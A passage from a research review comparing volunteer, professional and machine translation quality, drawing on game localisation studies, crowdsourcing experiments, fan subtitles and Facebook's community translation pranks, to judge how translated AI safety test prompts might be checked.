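
The teams used many of the same checks, though no team used all of them. The table shows which errors each check is suited to catching, judging by how it works.

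| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance test | Applicants who would make many mistakes | Occasional misreadings by good translators |
| Style guide | Mistakes in grammar, punctuation and layout | Misunderstood English |
| Glossary | One term translated in several ways | A wrong term that everyone uses |
| Votes | Clumsy wording, and wrong meanings if voters read the English | Fluent mistranslations that most voters like |
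| Comments and group discussion | Wrong meanings that at least one person questions | Misreadings that everyone shares |
| Revision, including careful moderator approval | Visible and hidden errors | Misreadings that the reviser shares with the translator |
| Playing the game | Untranslated lines, text that doesn't fit, crashes, and lines that contradict the action | Wrong meanings that suit the scene |
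| Player reports | Mistakes that confuse or annoy players | Wrong meanings that players accept |

Several of these checks deal mainly with visible errors, and the teams have plenty of people who can do them. Anyone who reads Turkish can report a typo in *Dota 2*. Finding hidden errors depends on the far fewer people who compare the translation with the original: the moderator and the more careful voters on Steam, the revisers of *Finding Paradise*, and whoever joins the discussion at Gaming.cat. If those people are busy, or if there is only one of them, a translation can go through many checks without anyone making that comparison.

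The interviews and questionnaires can't show how often this happens, because moderators can describe how approval works but can't count the mistakes that nobody found. Counting them requires comparing the finished texts, as Zorrakin-Goikoetxea did with four games translated by professionals and two translated by volunteers. *Minecraft* could be studied in a similar way, because volunteers translate its Java edition and professionals translate its Bedrock edition. A bilingual reader could compare the translations of English lines that appear in both editions and see which team understood them better.

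## Comparing volunteer and professional game translations line by line

*Análisis comparativo de un corpus de videojuegos traducidos* (Zorrakin-Goikoetxea, 2024) compares English and Spanish text from six games. In the two games that volunteers had translated, a Spanish-speaking player could notice something odd in about 23% of the segments, compared with about 3% in two games that professionals had translated and checked thoroughly. The study is much less informative about errors a player would not notice, because its list of errors had no category for a wrong meaning.

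### Choosing the six games

Zorrakin-Goikoetxea surveyed the developers of 1,619 games, picked at random from the 3,003 games released between 2006 and 2016 that Steam offered in Spanish. The developers of 172 games (10.6%) replied. They stated who had translated the game and rated, on six-point scales, how thoroughly they had prepared it for translation, revised the Spanish text and tested that text inside the game. The only volunteers in the study were those the developers had invited, so it covers crowd localisation and leaves out fan translation.

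Mainly small studios chose volunteers. *Bideo-jokoen lokalizazioaren ikerketa deskribatzailea* (Zorrakin-Goikoetxea, 2021), an earlier paper on the same survey, reports that 32% of companies with fewer than five employees preferred volunteers and 24% chose translation agencies. Among the largest companies, 93% chose agencies.

Zorrakin-Goikoetxea excluded games with no text, games written in Spanish and games with fewer than an estimated 30,000 players, which left 82. Fourteen of these fell into three groups: professional translators with thorough checks (five games), professionals with few checks (six), and volunteers with few checks (three). The study used the two games with the most text from each group.

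Developers rarely release their scripts, so Zorrakin-Goikoetxea transcribed the first 2,000 or so words of each game from popular YouTube videos of people playing it. One game had only about 1,300 words. The developers had answered in confidence, so the article doesn't name the games and nobody else can recheck the lines.

### What a Spanish-speaking player could notice

Zorrakin-Goikoetxea divided the text into segments, marked everything notable in the Spanish, and asked whether someone who played only in Spanish could notice it. Such a player would notice *atravezarlo*, a misspelling of *atravesarlo* ("go through it"), or an instruction that still contained the words "Left Mouse Button". The translator also merged "Thanks." and "Now close your gate!" into a single Spanish sentence, a harmless change that a player could notice only by comparing it with the English.

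The table gives the share of segments affected in each game. The letters stand in for the confidential titles.

| Game | Translators and checks | Noticeable in Spanish | Visible only against the English |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Professionals, thorough checks | 1.4% | 10.9% |
| B | Professionals, thorough checks | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| C | Professionals, few checks | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| D | Professionals, few checks | 7.3% | 11.3% |
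| E | Volunteers, few checks | 32.6% | 5.4% |
| F | Volunteers, few checks | 14.3% | 10.2% |

Noticeable faults affected an average of 2.7% of segments in games translated by professionals with thorough checks, 4.2% in those translated by professionals with few checks, and 23.4% in those translated by volunteers. Zorrakin-Goikoetxea writes that the volunteers' games had up to seven times more noticeable faults than the thoroughly checked ones, but the averages differ by a factor of nearly nine. Almost all the noticeable faults in the volunteers' games were errors. Because the study counts affected segments, a single wrong letter counts as much as an untranslated sentence.

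### Translators or checks?

Zorrakin-Goikoetxea concludes that the type of translator seems to matter more than the amount of checking. The averages fit that conclusion. Among professionals, the rate of noticeable faults was 1.5 percentage points higher when there were few checks, and using volunteers instead of professionals was associated with another 19 points.

But none of the 25 games with the highest ratings for preparation, revision and testing had volunteer translators, so the study had no volunteers with thorough checks. Checks may well help volunteers more than professionals, because volunteers leave more faults to find. If one careful reader of the Spanish had caught 80% of the noticeable faults, the volunteers' average would have fallen from 23.4% to about 4.7%, close to that of the professionals with few checks. The 80% is a guess, taken from the rate for visible errors in the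 earlier invented example, but a proofreader could fix most of these faults without knowing any English.

The sample is also very small, with only two games per group. Game C, which had few checks, had the lowest share of noticeable faults of all six games, so the data provide little evidence that checking helped the professionals. The gap between volunteers and professionals is more convincing, since even the better volunteer game had about twice as many faults as the worst professional one. If the type of translator made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 15 chance that the volunteers' games would be the worst two of the six.

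The studios differed too. Both companies behind the thoroughly checked games had localised games before, and none of the others had. An inexperienced studio may give its translators, volunteer or professional, worse files and less context. Both volunteer games came from studios with fewer than five employees, but so did games B and C. The sorting also probably wasn't blind, because Zorrakin-Goikoetxea had chosen the games by type of translator.

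Game E had an estimated 1.4 million players but still had noticeable faults in about a third of its segments. That seems to count against relying on players to report mistakes. However, a YouTube video only shows the version that was recorded, and the developer may have corrected the text later.

Zorrakin-Goikoetxea showed 569 players a clip from a volunteer-translated game and one from a professionally translated game. On a six-point scale, players most often rated the volunteers' translation 3 and the professionals' 5. The players were not a random sample. The volunteers' clip also included ungrammatical sentences, so the ratings mostly confirm that people dislike bad grammar.

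### No category for a wrong meaning

Volunteers did as well as the best-checked professionals on differences that are visible only when the translation is compared with the English. Both groups averaged 7.8%, compared with 10.5% for professionals with few checks. These figures are not enough to conclude that volunteers understood the English as well as the professionals did.

The study lists nine types of error: wrongly copied English constructions, contradictions between text and picture, typos, bad presentation, inconsistency, spelling, punctuation, untranslated text and unsuitable regional Spanish. A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning fits none of these unless the picture contradicts it. It would presumably be classed as a type of change, such as "modulation" or "discursive creation", along with the translator's deliberate changes. This probably explains why, in all six games, the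 study records no errors among the differences that can be seen only by comparing the translation with the English.

Many of those differences were probably deliberate. Zorrakin-Goikoetxea found in *Transcreación y adaptación cultural en videojuegos* that most developers let translators depart from the original to some extent. To count hidden errors, somebody would have to decide which changes altered the meaning, and perhaps ask the translators which ones they had intended.

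Omissions are easier to interpret, because the study counts them separately. On average, volunteers left something out in 0.6% of segments, compared with 1.5% for professionals with thorough checks and 3.4% for professionals with few. Some cuts may have been sensible, since subtitles have to be short. But a translator who leaves nothing out is valuable for a safety set, because dropping "without anyone noticing" from the biscuit prompt would turn a question about theft into an ordinary question about a tin.

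Zorrakin-Goikoetxea found only four contradictions between the text and the picture or sound, three of them in game F. Most involved a choice that English doesn't require, such as using the plural *vosotros* for "you" when the speaker was addressing one character. The translators probably hadn't seen the scene, and someone translating a list of prompts has no scene to look at either.

### A reversed clue in *Danganronpa 2*

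*Análisis de la calidad de una fantraducción* (Suárez Álvarez, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, did look for wrong meanings. It examines the Spanish fan translation of *Danganronpa 2: Goodbye Despair*, a Japanese murder mystery game that consists largely of dialogue. TranScene, a group with seven translators and two correctors, released the translation in December 2017 after about 20 months of work. They worked from the official English version, and no official Spanish version exists.

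Suárez Álvarez played the game, extracted the text of its main story and recorded 2,039 errors. They fall into these groups:

| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling, grammar and punctuation | 1,647 | 80.8% |
| Terminology | 311 | 15.3% |
| Accuracy, including untranslated text | 63 | 3.1% |
| Style, cultural references and layout | 18 | 0.9% |

The total looks worse than it is because only 177 of the errors were distinct and the rest were repeats. In 699 cases, the problem was inconsistent use between chapters of an optional accent on *solo* ("only") or on words such as *este* ("this"). One chapter accounted for 805 errors, mainly because its translator put ellipses after exclamation and question marks instead of before them.

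Most of these errors seem to have happened because the translators didn't coordinate their work. They capitalised the name of the characters' school in two ways, and gave prices in euros in two chapters and dollars in another. The team's software could find similar lines and store terms, which could have prevented some of these errors. A short style guide and one person reading the whole script would probably have removed hundreds of errors.

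The most serious accuracy error was a reversed direction in an otherwise correct Spanish sentence. A set of footprints that leads "from the beach house to the tunnel" in the English version leads from the tunnel to the beach house in the Spanish version. The direction rules out two characters as the people who left the footprints, so the error gives the player a false clue in a murder case.

TranScene had asked players to report mistakes, but the reversed footprints were still in the latest version when Suárez Álvarez examined it in 2024, more than six years after the first release. Either no player reported them or nobody corrected them. Players of this game have to study each clue, so they were unusually likely to notice a wrong meaning.

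There may be more errors like it. Suárez Álvarez couldn't load the fans' Spanish text into the program that contained the English and had to look up the original lines separately, which makes fluent mistranslations easy to overlook. The thesis also doesn't give the errors as a share of all segments, so its figures can't be compared with the percentages for the six games.

Suárez Álvarez graded each error by its effect on play and classed 2,021 as neutral, 12 as minor and six as major. None made the game unplayable. The six major errors were the footprints, a jumbled clue to a password, and untranslated menus for saving the game. This grading suits a game but not a set of AI safety tests, where even a slight shift in meaning can spoil a prompt.

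The fans also did some things very well. They translated signs in the background, which required editing the pictures, and invented jokes that work in Spanish. "Monokuma's Shopping Corner", named after the murderous bear who runs the game's contest, became *El Monokuma Inglés*, after the Spanish department store El Corte Inglés.

Suárez Álvarez concludes that fans' deep knowledge of a game doesn't make up for a possible lack of training. The thesis doesn't really test this, since it has no trained team to compare with TranScene. It does show that nine people who knew the story, had no commercial deadline and could see their lines in context still reversed the meaning of an important clue.

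### Two Turkish versions of *The Witcher 3*

Unlike *Danganronpa 2*, *The Witcher 3* has both an official Turkish version, by 23Studios, and a fan version. Sönmez (2023) compares the two in *The Rise of Multimodality*, a master's thesis at Boğaziçi University. Sönmez aimed to describe the translators' strategies, so the thesis is better evidence of how the versions differ than of which has fewer errors.

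The fan project began on an internet forum in September 2015. A group of ten translated 900,000 words and released the result in March 2016, a little over six months later. That is about 470 words per person every day, including weekends, before any revision. Some forum users doubted that anyone could translate well at that speed, so the team posted screenshots and videos of its work.

The team let other fans vote in comments on important decisions, such as how to handle monster names. It also opened a shared document where players could list changes they wanted. Sönmez shows one text from the game before and after a fan update, so the team changed at least some lines after release. The team was still updating its version in January 2023, long after the official one came out. Few paid projects would give a finished translation that much attention, though the official version also received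 an update in December 2022.

Users of the forum repeatedly called the fan version better, but they were judging it on taste rather than accuracy. They had reasons to be loyal to the translators, who were fellow members and had consulted them throughout. Many also disliked particular choices in the official version, such as its invented word for "witcher".

The distinction between amateurs and professionals was blurry for these two teams. Several members of 23Studios had earlier made a fan translation of *The Witcher 2*, led by Gökhan Halil Düzgün. The game's developer, CD Projekt Red, accepted it as the official Turkish version, though the translators weren't paid. This official endorsement is perhaps the strongest point in favour of fans here. But CD Projekt Red is Polish and may have been no better able to judge the Turkish than a company that tests AI models would be.

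Experts have not always found fan translations as good as professional ones. Zorrakin-Goikoetxea cites a 2016 study by Pérez Álvarez, who found more errors in a fan translation of *Final Fantasy VI* than in a professional one.

### From Spanish and Turkish to smaller languages

Spanish is one of the easiest languages in which to find volunteers, with more than 585 million speakers (Zorrakin-Goikoetxea, *The Use and Reception of Varieties of Spanish in Videogames*). *Bideojokoak euskaraz* (Zorrakin-Goikoetxea, 2025) describes games in Basque, which is also spoken in Spain, as scarce but increasing every year. Turkish has far fewer speakers than Spanish but still had enough volunteers to translate an enormous game that professionals were already working on.

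The volunteers' 23% therefore can't be used as an estimate for a language with few speakers online. Visible errors might be more common there because volunteers may have no reliable spell-checker and educated speakers may disagree about the correct spelling, whereas a Spanish volunteer can run a spell-checker and look up accent rules. Terminology, the second-largest group of errors in *Danganronpa 2*, could also cause more trouble if the language has no settled words for many technical things.

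Hidden errors are harder to predict. A Spanish speaker can look up almost any English idiom in dictionaries and online discussions, while someone working in a smaller language may have to work out the meaning through a third language. But good translators in a big language can usually find paid work. A volunteer project might attract some of the best translators in a language where little paid work exists. None of the three studies provides evidence on this.

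The shortage of second readers is a more certain problem. Two correctors and an audience of Spanish-speaking players missed TranScene's reversed clue, and a team of two or three would have fewer chances to catch such a mistake.

The comparison with thoroughly checked professionals also matters less in these languages, because an evaluator may not be able to hire any. The realistic alternatives may be a machine translation that nobody has read or no test in that language. Volunteers who leave a typo in every fourth line could still be the best choice, as long as somebody checks their lines against the English.

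## Experiments on untrained translators and on what audiences notice

Paid amateurs can come close to professional translators' scores if several people translate each sentence and somebody keeps the best version. Zaidan and Callison-Burch (2011) tested this in *Crowdsourcing Translation* on 1,792 Urdu sentences that already had four professional English translations each. Everyone worked on the same sentences, so the experiment could measure how much each check added, whereas in the game studies the text, the translators and the checks all varied at once.

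### Fourteen versions of every Urdu sentence

The translators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. They earned ten cents a sentence, so their motives differed from those of game fans. Amazon tells employers nothing about workers' education, and some of these "amateurs" may have studied translation.

The first round produced one translation per sentence, and the quality was poor, most likely because many workers had used translation software. Zaidan and Callison-Burch then displayed the Urdu as images, which workers couldn't paste into another program, and collected three more translations of each sentence. Workers in the United States edited the translations to make them more fluent, bringing the total to 14 versions per sentence. Five US workers also ranked the four unedited versions by fluency.

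Finally, a program chose one of the 14 versions. It used clues such as how natural the English looked, how closely each version resembled the others, how readers had ranked it, and how well the same worker's other translations matched professional ones.

The experiment measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases a translation shares with reference translations. Each professional's score compares their translations with those of the other three.

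| English text | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Machine translation of the time | 26.9 |
| Amateurs, no selection | 28.1 |
| Amateur version most similar to the other three | 34.4 |
| Amateur version that readers ranked best | 36.6 |
| Amateur version chosen with all the clues | 39.1 |
| Professionals | 42.4 |

Selection closed about three-quarters of the gap between the amateurs and the professionals. The workers' pay and Amazon's fee came to less than $1,500. The program also needed professional translations of about a tenth of the sentences, which would have cost roughly another $1,000. At the same rate, a professional translation of the whole set would have cost about $10,000, four times the combined cost of the workers and the partial professional translation.

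A team working in a low-resource language may have no professional translations to give the program. Without them, the program's choices scored 34.9, which is worse than taking the version readers ranked best. For future projects, Zaidan and Callison-Burch recommend a cheaper routine of collecting several translations, ranking them, and editing only the top-ranked one. This scored 38.7, though the program still used the professional translations.

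### Wrong meanings with high scores

BLEU compares wording, so it can give a high score to a translation with the wrong meaning. For a single sentence and a single reference, the calculation is:

BLEU = 100 × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word phrases that do, and so on up to four words. (A further penalty applies to translations that are too short.)

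Suppose the reference is "Explain how to empty the office biscuit tin without anyone noticing", and a translator writes "refill" instead of "empty". The translation still shares 10 of 11 words, 8 of 10 two-word phrases, 6 of 9 three-word phrases and 4 of 8 four-word phrases:

100 × (10/11 × 8/10 × 6/9 × 4/8)^(1/4) ≈ 70

Another translator writes "Describe a way of taking all the biscuits from the office tin unseen". The meaning is right, but the sentence shares no three-word phrase with the reference, so it scores 0. Researchers usually calculate BLEU over a whole set of sentences, often with several references, which makes such extreme results less likely. But a changed verb can still lower the score less than a harmless rewording does.

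The human checks had a similar weakness, because the editors and rankers focused on fluency and most of them probably couldn't read Urdu. One headline said that America would adopt a new strategy on Iran. A worker translated this as Obama and America weaving "new evil strategies against Iran". An editor who could read only the English might have corrected the spelling of Obama's first name and left "evil" in place.

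Comparing several translations reveals some of these errors. Three workers wrote that research had disproved an old belief that fasting helps with a fever, but a fourth wrote that research had proved it. Anyone who compared the four versions would see the contradiction without knowing any Urdu. Someone who edited only the fourth would produce a clear English sentence that said the opposite of the original.

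Zaidan and Callison-Burch also used the translations for their intended purpose, testing translation software. They scored six systems against each set of translations and checked how closely the scores agreed with those from professional references. The squared correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.81 for professional translations, 0.77 for selected amateur translations and 0.60 for unselected ones. It was only 0.08 for machine translation, even though its BLEU score was barely lower than that of the unselected amateur translations. Six systems are a small sample, but the result is a reason not to judge a translated test by its BLEU score.

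The direction of translation matters too. Most of the workers spoke Urdu natively and wrote English as a second language, so much of their trouble was with writing natural English. Volunteers who translate a safety set out of English would normally write in their own language. They would probably produce fewer clumsy sentences, and a larger share of their mistakes would come from misreading the English. A fluency ranking is poorly suited to catching those mistakes.

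### Selecting good translations and training translators

The workers in the Urdu experiment received brief instructions but no lessons, so training did not cause the rise in their translations' score from 28.1 to 39.1. Most of the gain came from the program's selection among different versions. When it could choose only among the four unedited versions, the score still reached 38.0, so the edited versions added about one point.

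Zaidan and Callison-Burch picked the amateur version of each sentence that was closest to the professional ones, to find out how good the best amateur translations were. These versions scored 43.8, slightly more than the professionals. The comparison favors the amateurs, because the best of four attempts was picked using the same professional translations that were used for scoring. But it suggests that at least one of the four workers had usually written something acceptable.

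Knowing which workers were good was almost as useful. Using the translation of each sentence by whichever of its four translators had the best overall record scored 40.6. A worker's record on sentences with known professional translations was also the most useful single group of clues in the real selection program. Steam's entrance test and its limit on newcomers' suggestions also identify good translators without making anyone better at translating.

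Selection can't fix a sentence that everyone got wrong. Training might help, if it taught translators to look up phrases that seem familiar or to recognise common traps. Measuring its effect would require training a random half of a group of recruits and checking everyone's work the same way, which the Urdu experiment didn't do. A follow-up, *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2014), also focused on what happens after the first draft, by pairing amateur translators with amateur editors.

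### Few workers for some large languages

In *Constructing Parallel Corpora for Six Indian Languages via Crowdsourcing*, Post, Callison-Burch and Osborne (2012) hired workers on Mechanical Turk to translate popular Wikipedia articles into English from Bengali, Hindi, Malayalam, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. They paid less than one cent a word, compared with about 30 cents a word for professional translation from Tamil.

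The researchers could not read any of the six languages, and an English-speaking company that commissions a translated safety test usually can't read the translation either. They paid workers to build bilingual dictionaries (for Hindi they used Google Translate). They then used these to make rough word-for-word versions of the articles, and rejected workers whose translations looked suspicious in comparison. This is a reasonable way to catch people who submit nonsense, but it would rarely expose a subtle misreading.

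The supply of workers did not follow the number of speakers. Malayalam had the fewest native speakers of the six languages, but its workers were the fastest and produced half a million words in just under a week. In *The Language Demographics of Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Pavlick, Post and colleagues, 2014), a survey of the site's bilingual workers, 219 people gave Malayalam as their native language and only 41 gave Bengali, which has about five times as many speakers. A language with many speakers may therefore provide few translators, at least on one website that pays in dollars and rupees.

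Post and colleagues had no professional translations to compare with, so they couldn't measure how accurate each language's workers were. Pavlick and colleagues measured this for single words by asking workers to translate words from 100 languages into English, including some with known translations. Among workers in countries where people plausibly speak the language, those translating from Telugu got 80% of the known words right, compared with 76% for Malayalam, 65% for Tamil and 63% for Hindi.

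Results for some other languages were much worse. Of the 115 people who took on Amharic, 99 were in places where it isn't commonly spoken, mostly India, and they got 1% of the known words right. The other 16 got 14%. Not all such scores are believable, since workers translating from Russian got only 15%, which suggests a fault in the test words. But the pay clearly attracted people who didn't know the language. Pavlick and colleagues also excluded 500 workers whose answers closely matched Google Translate's. Unpaid volunteers have less reason to cheat, although they might still use machine translation to save time.

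For every language except Malayalam, Post and colleagues also asked five workers to look at each original sentence and vote for the best of its four translations. For about 65% of the sentences, all five votes went to only one or two of the translations. Random voting would have produced this for only 18%. The workers evidently agreed about something, but we can't tell from the votes whether it was accuracy or pleasant English.

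The votes did little to improve the translation software that the researchers wanted to train. Urdu was the only language for which software trained on the winning translations was clearly better than software trained on randomly chosen ones. Post and colleagues therefore doubted that the extra checking was worth its cost. Their doubt makes sense for training data, because software that learns from tens of thousands of sentences can tolerate some bad ones. A set of safety tests is usually much smaller, so each bad translation affects the results more.

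### Two teams translate *Bastion*

In *A Study on the Effects of Translation Strategies on Video Game Immersion*, Yildiz (2025) asked five fans and four professionals to translate *Bastion* into Turkish and then had players try the translations. *Bastion* is a fantasy adventure game that takes about five hours to finish.

All five fans were translation students who hoped to work in the games industry, and two of them had been translating games for 21 months, longer than two of the professionals. The experiment compares students with people who had recently been students, so it provides little evidence about ordinary players.

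Both teams had only a summary of the game, short descriptions of the characters and two screenshots to work from. Yildiz didn't let them watch videos of the game or read about it online. Both divided up roles such as project manager and editor, and discussed lines they didn't understand. The fans wrote everything in a shared Google spreadsheet. The professionals used translation software and a separate program for finding errors, and planned for three different people to work on each text.

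The professionals' software also caused a problem by displaying a 17,000-word file as empty, which the team discovered only after translating the other files. The fans, who used a spreadsheet, reported no such problem. They struggled more with wordplay. One passage was based on the letters of the alphabet, which was difficult to translate because Turkish has no Q or W.

Twelve people then played each version without knowing who had translated it, and filled in a questionnaire about immersion, meaning how absorbed they felt in the game and its story. The fans' version had the higher average on five of the six measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Groups of 12 are too small to show that the versions were equally good. On concentration, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.4 points in the professionals' favour to 1.9 points in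 the fans' favour.

Nobody measured accuracy. The questionnaire covered comprehension, with statements such as "I can comprehend the game story clearly", and the two versions scored almost the same. But players who had never seen the English had no reason to object to either translation of "Battering Ram", which the thesis lists as a weapon. The professionals translated it as a battering ram, and the fans translated it as a sledgehammer.

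### What viewers of fan subtitles notice

An experiment with television subtitles did test whether people understood the content correctly. Orrego-Carmona (2016), in *A reception study on non-professional subtitling*, showed three clips from the American comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, each about three minutes long, to 52 students in Tarragona, Spain, half with good English and half with poor English. Each student saw one clip with the official Spanish subtitles from the DVD and the other two with subtitles from two different fan communities, in varying order.

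After each clip, the students answered seven questions about what they had seen and read. They averaged 5.91 correct answers with the official subtitles, 5.96 with those from the fan community aRGENTeaM and 5.37 with those from TusSeries.com. The difference was clearest on questions about the dialogue:

| Subtitles | Correct answers about the dialogue |
|---|---|
| Official DVD | 94.8% |
| aRGENTeaM | 93.6% |
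| TusSeries.com | 82.6% |

So one fan version worked as well as the official one and the other was clearly worse, but the students didn't seem to notice. Overall, the type of subtitles made no significant difference to how they rated their own comprehension or how easy they found the translation to follow. In one of the three clips, they even rated the TusSeries.com subtitles as easier to follow than the official ones.

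Eye-tracking, which records where people look, did show differences. Each pause of the eyes on the official subtitles averaged 178 milliseconds, compared with 197 and 202 for the fan versions. Longer pauses often mean that a text is harder to read, but the official subtitles were also slightly larger and less bright, which may explain some of the difference. The fan versions also left shorter gaps between subtitles, and viewers' eyes moved between text and picture less often. The share of subtitles that viewers skipped did not differ significantly.

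The eye-tracking results don't match the comprehension scores very well. The students' eyes paused longer on both fan versions, but only one led to more wrong answers. Measuring reading effort is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether people understood the meaning correctly.

A satisfied audience is also weak evidence of accuracy, because most of its members can't compare the translation with the original. Viewers who understand both languages are better able to. In *More than meets the eye*, Ragni studied people watching a clip with reversed subtitles, in which the soundtrack is in the viewers' own language and the subtitles are in a foreign one. These viewers noticed a discrepancy in the translation.

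Orrego-Carmona's questions had known answers, so they worked better than the ratings. A volunteer team could likewise ask someone who has seen only the translated biscuit prompt what the writer wants to do. The answer "put more biscuits in" would reveal the mistake, even if that person thought the translation was excellent.

### Professionals and current language models

Machine translation did slightly worse than unselected amateurs in the Urdu experiment, but that was in 2011. *Labadain-MedQA* (De Jesus and Nunes, 2026) compared a professional translator with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, on medical questions and answers in Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste with few digital resources. Two Tetun-speaking health professionals rated 100 texts without knowing who or what had translated them. The human translations averaged 4.43 out of 5, compared with 4.02 for the model's,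 and scored higher on both medical accuracy and fluency.

The model did well for a language with so little text online, and newer models may do better. But an average rating doesn't show how many translations were dangerously wrong. The result also depends on a single human translator, and the experiment included no amateurs.

Leading models still make some errors that a careful amateur would avoid. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 difficult examples in 109 languages, each submitted by one contributor and reviewed by another. In one example, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, so they must be men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses. The contributors chose examples because models fail on them, so the collection doesn't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary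 text.

Each example comes with a written rule describing the error to look for, such as using a feminine word for the nurses. The rule can help a checker who would have made the same mistake. For the biscuit prompt, the rule might be that the verb must mean taking biscuits out of the tin. Somebody who understands the English still has to write the rule, but only once for all languages.

*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) compared the output of four recent models with professional medical translations and reported BLEU scores between 36 and 39. The selected amateurs' score of 39.1 came from different texts and references, so these scores don't show whether the models or the amateurs would do better on the same prompts.

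No recent experiment appears to compare untrained people, professionals and current models on the same text. Such an experiment would need good judges, who may be hard to find for smaller languages. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that people who mark translation errors agree with each other too little to support even tentative conclusions, particularly in low-resource languages. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), native speakers of Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region, disagreed about which translation of an English sentence was most natural, even after the researchers told them which dialect to use.

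## Reported failures of volunteer translation

Experiments mostly test people who are trying to translate well or to earn money. In real projects, voters have sometimes wanted the worst translation to win, and some contributors have worked for years in languages they couldn't speak. Reports of these cases often show which check failed and who eventually noticed the problem.

### How a Turkish forum rewrote Facebook

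Facebook (2008) announced that nearly 1,500 users had translated its website into Spanish in less than four weeks and had approved every translation by voting. Anyone who switched on the translation application could click a phrase, see the English, suggest a translation, and vote other people's suggestions up or down. *Join Our Community of Translators* (Lenihan, 2011) observed the Irish translators and found that nobody tested whether new members knew the language. WeLiveSecurity's *incidents on facebook* (2010) explained that if enough people backed a different wording, the software put it on the site automatically.

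Automatic approval suited Facebook because its website changed constantly. Ghassan Haddad, who ran the company's translation work for five years, told Thicke in *Enterprise Innovators* that its technology chief did not want translation to delay new features under any circumstances. By late 2012 the site had about 120,000 pieces of text, and Facebook changed a couple of thousand of them each week. Approving every change by hand in 76 languages would have required roughly 150,000 decisions a week.

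On 28 July 2010, members of the Turkish discussion forum Inci Sözlük voted to replace Facebook's Turkish word for "Like" with an obscenity. They also changed the error message for an offline recipient to blame the size of the sender's penis, according to The Register's *Turkish pranksters load Facebook Translate with swears*. Softpedia's *Turkish system messages poisoned with bad words* (2010) reported that the organisers had asked everyone on the forum to join in. Because these voters had agreed on their answer beforehand, having more of them made the wrong result more certain.

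Facebook's staff reversed the changes the same day, so the obscenities probably lasted only hours. Rik Ferguson, an adviser at the security company Trend Micro, followed the attack as it happened. Many Turkish users must have noticed it too, because "Like" is such a common word.

Facebook's Spanish version had similar trouble around the same time. Gawker's *Did Facebook Just Get Hacked?* reports that a user sent in a screenshot of vulgar Spanish and said that a Turkish phrase containing the forum's name had replaced the link for "unlike". The voters may not have known any Spanish, but they could still outvote people who did. An entrance test like Steam's would have kept many of them out.

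Haddad told Computerwoche that Turkish had more than 30,000 contributors, twice as many as French. Haddad also said that the application's designers had tried to minimise sabotage, and that professional translators checked every language after its trial stage. Ellis, a Facebook engineer, wrote in *A Case Study in Community-Driven Translation of a Fast-Changing Website* (2009) that those professionals concentrated on the most frequently viewed text. They had presumably checked the Turkish for "Like", but a later vote could still replace it. A safety set would have the same weakness if anyone could change a prompt after its revision.

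### Weighted votes and natural wording

Six months later, the menu that French Facebook users saw when reporting somebody included a complaint, in ungrammatical French, that the little brother of one "Dylan Zéroosiix" had insulted them in a chat. Pranksters had voted it in, according to The Register's *Facebook system messages subverted by French pranksters*. The security company Sophos publicised the option, but it is unclear how long it had been there. A group could still get a bogus translation onto the site, whatever Facebook had changed since July.

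By the time of the interview with Thicke, Facebook's software rated volunteers by how others had voted on their translations, and a trusted volunteer's vote counted for perhaps three or four points instead of one. Professionals also reviewed volunteers' work, but they were told to change a translation only if it was wrong.

Haddad didn't connect these safeguards with the pranks, and some of the ideas were probably older. A Facebook patent application, *Community Translation on a Social Network* (Wong, Grimm and colleagues, 2013), describes weighted votes, a button for flagging offensive translations, and a "controversy index" for disputed ones. It continues a series of filings that began in December 2007. The application doesn't show that the website used any of these features.

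Weighted votes would make a prank harder without preventing it. If 100 forum members each cast a one-point vote, 25 trusted volunteers with four points each would have to notice the phrase and vote the other way to cancel them out. The controversy index flags translations with almost as many votes against as for, such as 100 for and 98 against, so it would miss a prank that nobody had yet opposed.

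The flagging button is more promising against obscenities, because a single offended reader can alert the staff. It would rarely expose a hidden error.

Jiménez-Crespo, in *From many one*, views the voting system much more favourably. A professional evaluator can judge whether a phrase is correct but may only be guessing whether users find it natural, especially on a new kind of website with few examples to imitate. Votes from thousands of users measure this directly. Jiménez-Crespo also describes a final stage in which professionals check all the translations for consistency. The paper doesn't mention the pranks, although it describes the application as it was in October 2011, more than a year after the Turkish one.

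This is a good argument for letting users choose the label on a button. Jiménez-Crespo points out that a translated website only needs to work in its own language, without representing an earlier text. Evaluators want to compare a model's answers across languages, so a translated red-team prompt has to match the original. Facebook found that voting worked well for short phrases but not for whole paragraphs or help pages, so voting may be a poor way to choose translations of longer prompts.

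Haddad told Thicke that professionals had graded the volunteers' translations in several languages as A, B or fail, and that 93% received an A or a B. That is impressive for unpaid work, but at that failure rate, about 22 prompts in a test of 315 would be unusable. He also said that in an experiment with Chinese, people rated the volunteers' versions as better than or equal to the professionals' in 45% of cases. Haddad had asked them which version they liked best, so a fluent mistranslation could have won. He was also assessing a system that he had spent five years building.

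### Too few speakers to object

Facebook published translations from trusted volunteers immediately, without a vote. This stopped a mob from voting in a bad translation but made the text depend on a few people. Haddad said that a handful of volunteers did most of the work in each language. Volunteers became trusted through other volunteers' votes, so their trusted status was only as reliable as the voters' knowledge of the language.

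In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an administrator of the Scots Wikipedia, which volunteers write, had written a large share of its articles without knowing Scots. Scots is a close relative of English, and about 1.5 million people in Scotland said in the 2011 census that they could speak it. The administrator was an American teenager who had started contributing at 12 and had created more than 20,000 articles. Many were English text with individual words swapped for Scots ones or respelled to look Scottish.

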